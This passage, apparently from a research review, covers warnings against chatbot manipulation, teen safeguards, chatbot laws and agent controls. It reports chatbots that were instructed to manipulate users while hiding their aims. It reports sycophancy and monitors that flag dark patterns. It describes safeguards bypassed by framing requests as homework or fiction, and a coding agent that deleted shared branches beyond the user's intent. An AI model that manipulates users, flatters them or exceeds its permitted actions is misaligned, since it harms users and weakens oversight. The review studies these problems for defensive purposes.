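Some earlier research had suggested that AI labels would work. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds. Results on conspiracy theories are mixed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites a study of 554 people in which a chatbot weakened beliefs about COVID-19 more when participants thought it was human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the chatbot worked about equally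 well whether participants thought it was a human or an AI. An authorship label offers little protection in a chat window, but it may still be useful on social media, where readers often cannot tell who wrote a post.

### Warnings about the intention to persuade

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card with more information. The card warned them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted part of those instructions, including the order to hide its purpose. Opinions in this group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups.

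These participants wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they did not escape the chatbot's influence by leaving early. They reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and they had a lower opinion of the campaign behind it. The card disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its order to keep quiet all at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its aim may put people off more than the aim itself.

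Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning that requires no knowledge of the particular chatbot, because anyone who wants to use a chatbot to manipulate people is unlikely to publish its instructions. Before the conversation, participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

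In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.8 points, measured as the average of five answers, one of which was a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. In another group, who also read which side the AI would take, the reduction was 3.5 points. The extra detail had no clear additional effect, but each estimate had a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could have missed a modest one.

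Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1%, with a confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The average reduction was about 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people without a warning. This differs from the 48.1% estimate because the researchers converted each of 32 comparisons into a percentage before averaging them. The 48.1% estimate is therefore less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

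The true share could also be higher. The chatbot argued against the starting position of everyone with a clear opinion. Some of those people would have given a more moderate answer the second time anyway, and no warning could prevent that part of the shift.

The warning did not clearly reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell by an extra 0.8 points out of 100, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 2.4 points.

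### DISARM and the chatbot's own plan

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, went further and pointed out manipulation as it happened. Their interface, DISARM, works like this:

1. The user asks for advice, for instance about managing money, and reads the chatbot's first three replies without any warning.
2. A notice then appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply, which is emotional, cognitive or social.
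3. After a short tutorial, the user can continue. Each reply that contains a manipulative tactic carries a small tag.
4. Clicking on a reply highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic (such as flattery), explains how it may work and describes the hidden aim it may serve.
5. A summary in the style of a nutrition label counts the tactics and the affected replies so far.

The researchers tested DISARM on 488 Americans, who each sent at least seven messages to a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about half of the shift to all of it.

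Before writing each reply, the chatbot made a plan that chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM's interface displayed what the plan contained, so it did not have to detect any manipulation. The researchers had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels matched theirs hardly better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% therefore shows what a warning system might achieve with access to the chatbot's plans, which an outsider monitoring a company's chatbot would not have.

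The chatbot also had instructions to back off when the user resisted, so some people may have changed their beliefs less because the warnings led them to object and the chatbot then pushed less hard. Participants saw the notice, tags, explanations and summary together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The initial notice may have accounted for much of the effect, given how well a general warning worked in the political experiments.

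### AI Watchdog and four ways to warn

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog to work without access to the chatbot's plans. A separate model, Llama 3.3, reads each exchange, and an animated dog beside the chat barks when the model detects a dark pattern. The model checks for five such patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user did not ask about, and harmful suggestions.

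In the experiment, 150 Americans planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers scripted it to use a dark pattern in ten of its 28 replies, each followed by a choice for the participant. They randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

| Group | What participants did | Followed the chatbot's steer | Manipulative replies flagged |
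|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Completed the tasks | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Advance warning | Read a briefing on the five patterns first | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Advance warning with exercise | Also wrote an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning | Saw the dog bark, and could dismiss its question | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning with forced reflection | Had to write an answer to the question before continuing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

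Only the immediate warning that people could dismiss produced a statistically significant drop in compliance. In one choice, the chatbot favoured a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half of the people who got no help picked that hotel (15 of 30), compared with 13% of those who got this warning (four of 30).

The researchers had expected forced reflection to work best, because it has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions. They suspect that writing an answer distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. People may also have resented having to write the answer.

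The other versions may also have worked. Compliance was about 12 points lower with the two advance warnings, and a larger study may well confirm that effect. The four versions did not clearly differ from one another, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect of the dismissible warning anywhere between 8 and 28 points. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an immediate warning is better than none, but weak evidence that it is better than a briefing beforehand.

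### Noticing and resisting

Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative replies. The immediate warning reduced compliance but did not increase flagging or awareness. Afterwards, people who received the warning rated the presence of dark patterns at 3.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 in the group without help.

This is odd, because the dog had barked about 13 times and named the suspected pattern each time. Perhaps people saw no point in flagging patterns the dog had already named, but that would not explain the awareness scores. Or they may not have believed the dog's warnings, in which case simply being interrupted may have made them more careful.

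Warnings about sycophancy produced the opposite result. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat that read in part, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Another version of the banner added that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being.

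Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. Neither clearly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings may still have had a small effect on feeling in the right, since the margins of error include a fall of up to 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, and the banners did not reduce that feeling.

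*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which warnings also failed. Participants wrote about a social issue while an AI suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the AI's whether they were warned about its bias before writing, afterwards, or not at all. According to Scientific American, the opinions of people who used none of the suggestions moved too.

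DISARM changed people's perceptions and beliefs more than their intentions. Its users rated the chatbot's intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 among people without it. Their intention to follow the chatbot's advice also fell, but by less in standardised terms. With the tags on screen, users still went along with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

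A company could therefore be misled if it tested a warning by asking people whether they had noticed it or trusted the chatbot less, since the banners about flattery would pass that test and AI Watchdog's most effective warning would fail it.

### Why the "Sponsored" label did less

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about 14% of the chatbot's influence, and even that reduction could be due to chance. Influence here means how far the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book exceeded the 20% expected if they had chosen at random.

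| Warning or label | When people saw it | Outcome | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI identity (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during | Shift in political opinion | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| AI identity, aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Before and during | Shift in political opinion | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| General or specific warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Before | Shift in political opinion | 8.4 points | About 2 points less, or 48% by the pooled estimate |
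| Tactic and hidden aim (Smith and colleagues) | From the third reply | Shift towards a harmful belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Dismissible warning (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | After each detected reply | Followed the chatbot's steer | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels (Salvi and colleagues) | Before and during | Chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% |

Sample size is a poor explanation for the difference. About 400 people used each version of the bookshop, compared with 30 in each AI Watchdog group. The bookshop's margin of error allows for a reduction of at most about 30% of the chatbot's influence, well below half. The AI Watchdog study is more likely to have overestimated its effect, because a small study usually reaches statistical significance only when its estimate happens to be large.

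Timing does not explain the difference either. Shoppers saw the warning before they started and the labels while they shopped, much like the participants who read the chatbot's instructions on a card and then saw a banner.

The content of the warning matters more. The two cards in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment appeared at the same time and in the same place, but only the one that revealed the aim and instructions worked. The shoppers had some idea of the chatbot's intentions, because they knew it would promote some books. But the labels were on the sponsored books, while much of the persuasion seems to have come from how the chatbot played down the others. The labels didn't warn shoppers that a flat description of a rival book was also part of the sales pitch.

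The effect of a warning also depends on whether people have another basis for deciding. Someone who distrusts a political chatbot can keep their original opinion, but a shopper who has not yet chosen a book has no earlier choice to keep. The sponsored books were no worse than the rest, so distrusting the sales talk gave shoppers no reason to pick a different one. In the AI Watchdog study, people could check the hotels' prices and ratings. Warnings can therefore protect choices as well as beliefs, at least when people have some other basis for choosing.

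This would also explain why the warnings about flattery failed, since falling back on your own view of a quarrel does not protect you from a chatbot that agrees with that view. The autocomplete experiments are harder to explain this way.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just read that an AI will try to change their opinion can infer that they are supposed to resist. Moving a slider less had no consequences for participants, whereas the shoppers expected to receive the book they chose. Such guessing probably inflated the opinion results somewhat. It cannot easily explain all of them, because the warnings about flattery and biased autocomplete gave similar hints and changed little. Measuring opinions again a few weeks later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, would be a better check.

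### False alarms and missed manipulation

In the group with dismissible warnings, AI Watchdog flagged about four of the 18 replies that the researchers had scripted as harmless and missed just over one of the ten manipulative ones. The warnings on harmless replies made up about a third of all warnings. Most of them were false alarms, since human coders found manipulation in only 2% of a sample of the harmless replies.

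The share would be much higher in everyday use, where manipulation is presumably rarer. If one reply in 50 were manipulative, a detector with the same error rates would catch about 17 of the 20 manipulative replies in every 1,000 and give about 220 false alarms. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong, so a user who checked a few would have good reason to ignore the rest.

A reply that should carry a warning but doesn't can also do harm, if people assume that anything without a warning is safe. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which warnings on some items made the unlabelled ones more credible, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar problem with labels on AI-generated images. People became more sceptical of true claims shown with a labelled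 image, and more willing to believe false claims shown with a human-made one. The chatbot experiments did not measure whether replies without a warning gained credibility.

### Repeated warnings and subtle influence

Each of these experiments took place in a single session. People learn to ignore security warnings that they see every day, and they could learn to ignore a banner above every chat too. Researchers could test this by adding a group with warnings to a trial lasting weeks, like the one by Velez and colleagues. But the chatbot in that trial changed opinions so little that a warning would have had almost no persuasion to prevent.

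Warnings are hard to test against subtle manipulation. Researchers choose strong persuasion because a reduction in a large effect is easier to measure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, picked issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Smith and colleagues made their chatbot subtler after people in a pilot study recognised its manipulation without help, but it still followed explicit instructions to manipulate.

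Many chatbots influence people without being told to. If a model flatters users because of its training, there is no hidden instruction to disclose on a card, and the company may not know how strong the tendency is.

### The cost to accurate advice

The chatbots in the successful tests all pushed a fixed position or a harmful aim, so a warning that made people reject everything the chatbot wrote would have looked like a success.

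A warning that halved all persuasion, good or bad, would also halve a chatbot's ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of general trust in AI, but people who still trust AI in general could dismiss an accurate argument after reading a warning.

A fairer test would randomly assign people to an honest or a misleading chatbot, each with or without a warning. A good warning would make the misleading chatbot much less persuasive while having little effect on the honest one. A general warning seems less likely to do this than one that describes a specific tactic, because it gives people no way to tell the two chatbots apart. Correcting false claims after the conversation, as Costello and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem, but someone has to know which claims were false.

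### Who would run the monitor

The company that operates a chatbot is best placed to reveal its instructions, but it has little reason to do so when they are manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. DISARM depends even more on the operator's honesty, because it relies on the chatbot's plan and a dishonest operator could show users a false one.

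An independent monitor would not depend on the operator's honesty, but it would have to read every message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of respondents rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They argue a monitor should run on the user's own device, although their prototype sent the messages to a model that the researchers hosted.

They also want independent audits of the monitor. A monitor that tracked many users could identify which are easiest to steer. AI Watchdog's warnings changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, so a dishonest company could use the same method to turn customers away from a competitor's products.

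## Safeguards for young and distressed users

A warning about manipulation only helps people who can step back and reconsider. A 13-year-old or someone planning suicide may not be able to, so companies have built other protections for these users, many of whom are children. In the UK, eight in ten children use chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

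Much of the independent evidence concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. It is a set of filters, prompts and settings that OpenAI turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The fullest test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which used more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that receives money from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so differences in the results may not come from the teen settings.

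### Helpline messages

The most common safeguard is a message that refers a user in crisis to a helpline, a doctor or a trusted adult. Three child psychiatrists chose 201 of the institute's prompts that called for a referral. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| ChatGPT's reply | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
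| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any helpline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point fall in replies with any resource amounts to about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in replies with helpline numbers is harder to dismiss because it was concentrated in a few subjects. Replies about depression named a helpline 63% of the time before the launch and 3% after it. For suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%, and 12% of those replies offered no resource in either round. For drugs, the share naming a helpline rose from 4% to 58%.

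A referral is only part of a good answer. The institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT repeatedly told a user with an eating disorder to talk to her mother and see a doctor. But it had almost stopped asking safety questions, such as whether the user felt faint. The share of its replies that contained a question fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards. A request to choose between two versions of a reply interrupted one conversation about hearing voices. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that did not need them, which could teach teenagers to skip the message.

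A helpline number can also appear beside harmful information. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, asked 30 questions about suicide, eating disorders and drugs from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Its report, *Safety Not Found*, classified 49 of the 120 first answers as harmful, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Researchers then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting them as homework or fiction, which raised the total to 98. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that ChatGPT said it could not create menus for extreme calorie limits, then supplied examples. The questions were designed to be difficult, so these figures do not show how often teenagers receive such answers.

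Companion chatbots seem to respond worse than general chatbots to teenagers in health emergencies. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for Virginia's legislature, cites a study in which researchers posed as teenagers in such emergencies. General chatbots referred them to specific resources 73.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots.

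All these tests score what the chatbot wrote. They do not measure whether people call the helpline or are less likely to hurt themselves, and no study seems to have measured this.

### Changing the model or stopping the conversation

A company can also pass a worrying conversation to a more restrictive model. OpenAI does this for emotional requests with a "safety router", according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI says its "thinking" model, which works through a problem before answering, applies safety rules more consistently. Character.AI has used a separate, more conservative model for under-18s.

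Routing distressed users to a different model could plausibly help. JCOTS cites a 2026 study in which models trained for mental health support handled crises significantly better than general ones. However, the study did not test the effect of switching between models, and no study appears to have measured the outcomes of routing. The router also has to detect distress first, and some users may experience a sudden change of tone as rejection.

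In the institute's tests before and after the launch, ChatGPT reliably redirected romantic and sexual role-play by refusing the request and offering something safer. It was less reliable with violence. When asked to act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it refused in one sentence and began the scene in the next. When a user who had described hearing voices claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to delete the symptoms from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult.

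Ending the conversation prevents further bad replies but may leave someone in danger with nobody to talk to. In 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive chats, but told them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. Common Sense Media argues that chatbots should aim to hand users over to human care quickly in mental health conversations. That seems better than closing the chat, but it requires someone available to take over.

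### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and teenager link their accounts, software looks for signs of danger and trained staff review what it flags. The staff may then notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm and, since August 2026, eating disorders. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish version of its parental controls page, adds that since July 2026 the company has told parents if it bans their child's account for violent activity.

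Two independent tests found that alerts often failed to arrive:

| Tester and accounts | Time linked before the test | Alerts received |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, more than a dozen new free accounts | Under three hours for some, longer for others | None |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, one paid account before the launch | Not stated | Two, after three hours and three days |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, one paid account after the launch | Not stated | Two, within an hour |
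| Center for Countering Digital Harm, four free accounts | At least a day | One in the UK, two in Ireland, none in the US or Canada |

The institute's new accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for between five minutes and an hour. OpenAI objected that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and updated a help page to explain this. It told ABC News that most of the testing might have finished before then. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer but did not say how many, so OpenAI's objection could explain many of the missing alerts.

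It cannot explain the Center's results, because those accounts had been linked for at least a day. Researchers checked the American and Canadian parents' accounts for five days after the test and found no alerts. The test also casts doubt on the institute's explanation that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, although the accounts were new.

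Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts work. If two of four parents receive an alert, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) quotes the Center's statement that alerts failed "in almost all cases", which must refer to conversations rather than families. Some alerts were also missing by design, since drug use is not among the alert topics OpenAI has announced, but the missing alerts about eating disorders are harder to excuse.

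Even a working alert has limits. The alerts the institute received did not include the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was hours or days old. A teenager can refuse to link accounts or unlink them later, although The Decoder reports that parents are told when a teenager unlinks. Alerts can also endanger a child whose distress comes partly from a parent. One of the institute's fictional teenagers had an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

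Teenagers also need to know what will stay private. In one test, ChatGPT told the user of a 16-year-old's account that it would not contact parents, even though parental alerts were on. No outcome study shows whether these alerts prevent harm or lead teenagers to confide less.

### Estimating age and excluding under-18s

Protections for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers. OpenAI uses a model that estimates age from the account's history, the times of use, the topics of conversation and the age the user gives. Adults it misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company.

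The institute tried to trigger this system with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT sometimes correctly stated that the user was 13, but no account switched to the teen version. A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use, but a user's direct statement that they are 13 should be enough to prompt a check.

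A more sensitive system for identifying children would catch more of them but also restrict more adults, who might then have to provide an identity document. JCOTS warns that age checks lead to more data collection and that users can get around many of them. These drawbacks may be acceptable when limiting access to sexual role-play, but are harder to justify when limiting help with homework.

In 2025 Character.AI went further and banned under-18s from open-ended chat. The ban removes the risk for children who obey it, but there appears to be no study of what they did next. Some may have lost a companion they were attached to, as Replika's users did after its abrupt update. Others could move to a general chatbot. JCOTS cites a survey of American teenagers in which 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. In a UK survey of teenagers who used AI companions, the most popular was ChatGPT. A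 ban on products sold as companions would therefore miss most of this use.

### Breaks and quiet hours

OpenAI tells teenagers that ChatGPT may remind them to take a break. The institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. Other testers sent close to 400 prompts across several chats over three hours and saw none. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could spend all evening on ChatGPT without seeing one.

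A break reminder also has to make it easy to leave the chat, which ChatGPT's has not always done. No outcome study shows that these reminders reduce chatbot use or improve sleep.

Parents can set Quiet Hours, which block access to ChatGPT for a chosen period. Teenagers could get around them only by changing the time zone on their device. Study Hours, a setting meant to make ChatGPT tutor students instead of doing their homework, was easier to bypass. Deleting a short prefix from the message turned it off, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

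### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

Google periodically reminds users under 18 that its chatbot is not human, and several laws now require such notices. Supporters argue that a fluent, affectionate chatbot can make people forget that they are talking to a machine. This matters most for young children and for people who come to believe that a chatbot is sentient. A notice also interrupts a long conversation, which may help whatever its wording.

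The argument against regularly reminding users that a chatbot is not a person is that lonely users already know. For someone who has turned to a companion chatbot because they have nobody else, the reminders could deepen the loneliness, perhaps at the worst moment. They might also encourage people to confide more, since many teenagers like chatbots because they do not feel judged by them.

The evidence supports part of each argument. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that most reminders add no information, but their participants were discussing politics, not seeking comfort. The distress of Replika's users shows that a sudden change in a companion can hurt people, although a notice is a much smaller change. However, the cold chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial were no worse for emotional health than the friendly ones. A few reminders therefore seem unlikely to harm the average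 adult, though the trial is weak evidence about isolated people.

Neither side seems to have a trial that randomly assigned lonely users to receive reminders that the chatbot is an AI and measured how they felt weeks later. Until one exists, the strongest case is for showing a clear notice at the start and answering honestly when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI. Frequent pop-ups during an emotional conversation carry more risk, and their benefit is uncertain.

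The way the chatbot talks can also undermine the notice. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not imply to under-18s that it has feelings. Yet it told the institute's testers that its favourite colour was "probably deep blue". Its replies to 168 prompts about friendship and development had also hardly changed since the launch.

### What the laws require

Two American state laws serve as models for these safeguards. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. The table lists their main interface requirements, as passed.

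| Duty | New York | California | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is not human | To everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | To anyone who might reasonably be misled, and to all known minors, with a reminder every three hours | Most users already know. Effect on lonely users untested |
| Suggest a break | No | To known minors, every three hours | No outcome study |
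| Respond to suicidal users | Detect the signs and refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user, prevent suicidal content and publish the procedure | Referrals are often missing. Effect on self-harm unknown |
| Limit sexual content for minors | No | Take reasonable measures against explicit images and against urging minors to have sex | ChatGPT refused sexual role-play in tests |

According to OpenAI's figures, teenagers use ChatGPT for far less than three hours a day on average, so a reminder every three hours would reach only very heavy users. They may be the right people to reach, but the reminder could miss them too if the timer restarts with each new chat. Both laws refer to "continuing" interactions, which leaves it unclear whether a new chat restarts the timer.

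California's duties towards minors apply when the operator knows the user's age. A court may have to decide whether a company knows a user is 13 when its chatbot has just said so but its age system still classifies the account as an adult's. Injured users can sue under California's law for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives them a reason to raise the question. In New York, the attorney general enforces that state's law.

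Other states have followed. Utah has required mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI since May 2025, and JCOTS counts 16 states that had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July 2026. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including some that involve AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

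### Regulating content or design

Virginia has not yet passed a chatbot law. Its legislature sent two bills to JCOTS for study. Both would require a permanent notice that the chatbot is not human and a pop-up every 30 minutes. A teenager who chatted for five hours would see at least nine pop-ups, compared with one under the three-hour rule. No evidence shows which interval is better, and people may stop reading a message they see nine times a night.

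HB 635 would ban minors from companion chatbots capable of, among other things, encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. That could bar minors from nearly all of them, since no developer can guarantee that a model will never write such things. SB 796 covers general chatbots as well as companion ones. It would require large operators to look for emotional dependence and to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user shows signs of a mental health crisis. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate would result in many unneeded calls to the police or ambulance services.

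JCOTS recommends regulating design features rather than content. It names sycophancy, human-like design, tactics that prolong conversations and obstacles to leaving. It recommends this mainly because these features appear in all kinds of chatbots, whatever companies call them, so a law limited to "companions" would miss much of the harm. Design is also easier to control in advance than content, because an inspector can check whether an app has a plain exit button but can't check whether its model will ever write something dangerous.

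The distinction between design and content is less clear for chatbots than for social media, because much of a chatbot's design consists of text. A plea not to leave, for example, is both. A law that regulates only design could also miss the most serious failures, such as a polite, unemotional reply that helps someone plan a suicide. It may be better to restrict tactics that keep people talking and, separately, to require a tested response to a narrow set of emergencies. This approach fits the evidence, which shows that manipulative farewells prolong conversations and that chatbots sometimes mishandle crises, but not that design features cause illness across the population.

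JCOTS acknowledges that last gap but still favours legislation, because the worst harms are severe and voluntary measures have drawbacks. It also wants laws to produce better evidence. HB 635 would make companies publish safety tests and quarterly figures on how often they direct users to mental health support, while SB 796 would give them 15 days to report a known death or suicide attempt linked to a chatbot. California will require annual reports on crisis referrals from July 2027. Referral counts will show how often a company's system reacts, but not how many users it missed or whether those it referred got help.

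## Confirmation, preview and undo for agents

The safeguards for teenagers and people in distress mostly deal with what a chatbot writes. People who use agents also need control over what the software does. Suppose someone tells an agent to "clean up my old files" to free up space on a laptop. They mean old downloads, but the agent counts anything they haven't opened for a year as old, including their tax records and scanned family photos.

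### Seven controls and one request

An agent's designer can give the user at least seven controls, each of which could catch a different mistake.

| Control | What happens with this request | Mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The agent asks what counts as old, and whether to delete or archive | It has misread the request |
| Plan | The agent lists the folders it will search and the rule it will apply | It intends to search the tax folder |
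| Limits | The agent can change files only in the Downloads folder | It tries to delete family photos stored elsewhere |
| Confirmation | The agent asks before permanently deleting 400 files | It takes a drastic step that the user did not expect |
| Record of changes | The user gets a list of every file moved, changed or deleted | It has overwritten one file with another of the same name |
| Staging | Deletions take effect only when the user accepts them | It has selected the wrong files |
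| Undo | The user restores the deleted files | Nobody noticed the mistake until afterwards |

Questions and plans depend on the agent describing its intentions correctly, but limits and staging don't if other software enforces them. Typing "only touch Downloads" into the request is weaker protection because agents don't always follow explicit instructions.

### Questions and plans

Vague requests have already caused this kind of error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

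In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents misread what the user wanted in 27% of breakdowns, and in 44% of those cases the user had left something important out of the request. A well-timed question might therefore have prevented about 12% of all breakdowns.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped work by itself, it was to offer a choice of approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures don't show whether it asked at the right moments. An agent that is confident about what a vague word such as "old" means has no reason to ask, and agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to which of their answers are wrong.

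A plan can reveal a misunderstanding that the agent has not noticed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to take a single action. People probably read plans more closely, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as a way to spare users from approving each step. However, the plan has to be specific, because a user can't tell from "Remove old files from Documents" that the agent will delete the tax records.

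Users can also check an agent's work partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. People checked the work only at the end in one version, and in the other they also checked it at points chosen by a mathematical model. The model compared the time each check takes with the time needed to find an error and redo everything after it.

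The extra checks cut the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. They shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early, saved almost no time when it came in the middle, and made the task 4.5% longer when it came late. The study measured time, and participants could always have the agent redo a faulty step. The check has to come before a permanent deletion, even if that is slower.

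### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in an earlier post. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with the share falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was introducing an alternative to these prompts.

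Programmers' own accounts support this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful with permission prompts over time, and a fifth said they approved them by default. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. One interviewee, who asks agents to justify deletions, said an agent had asked for permission to delete the whole C drive.

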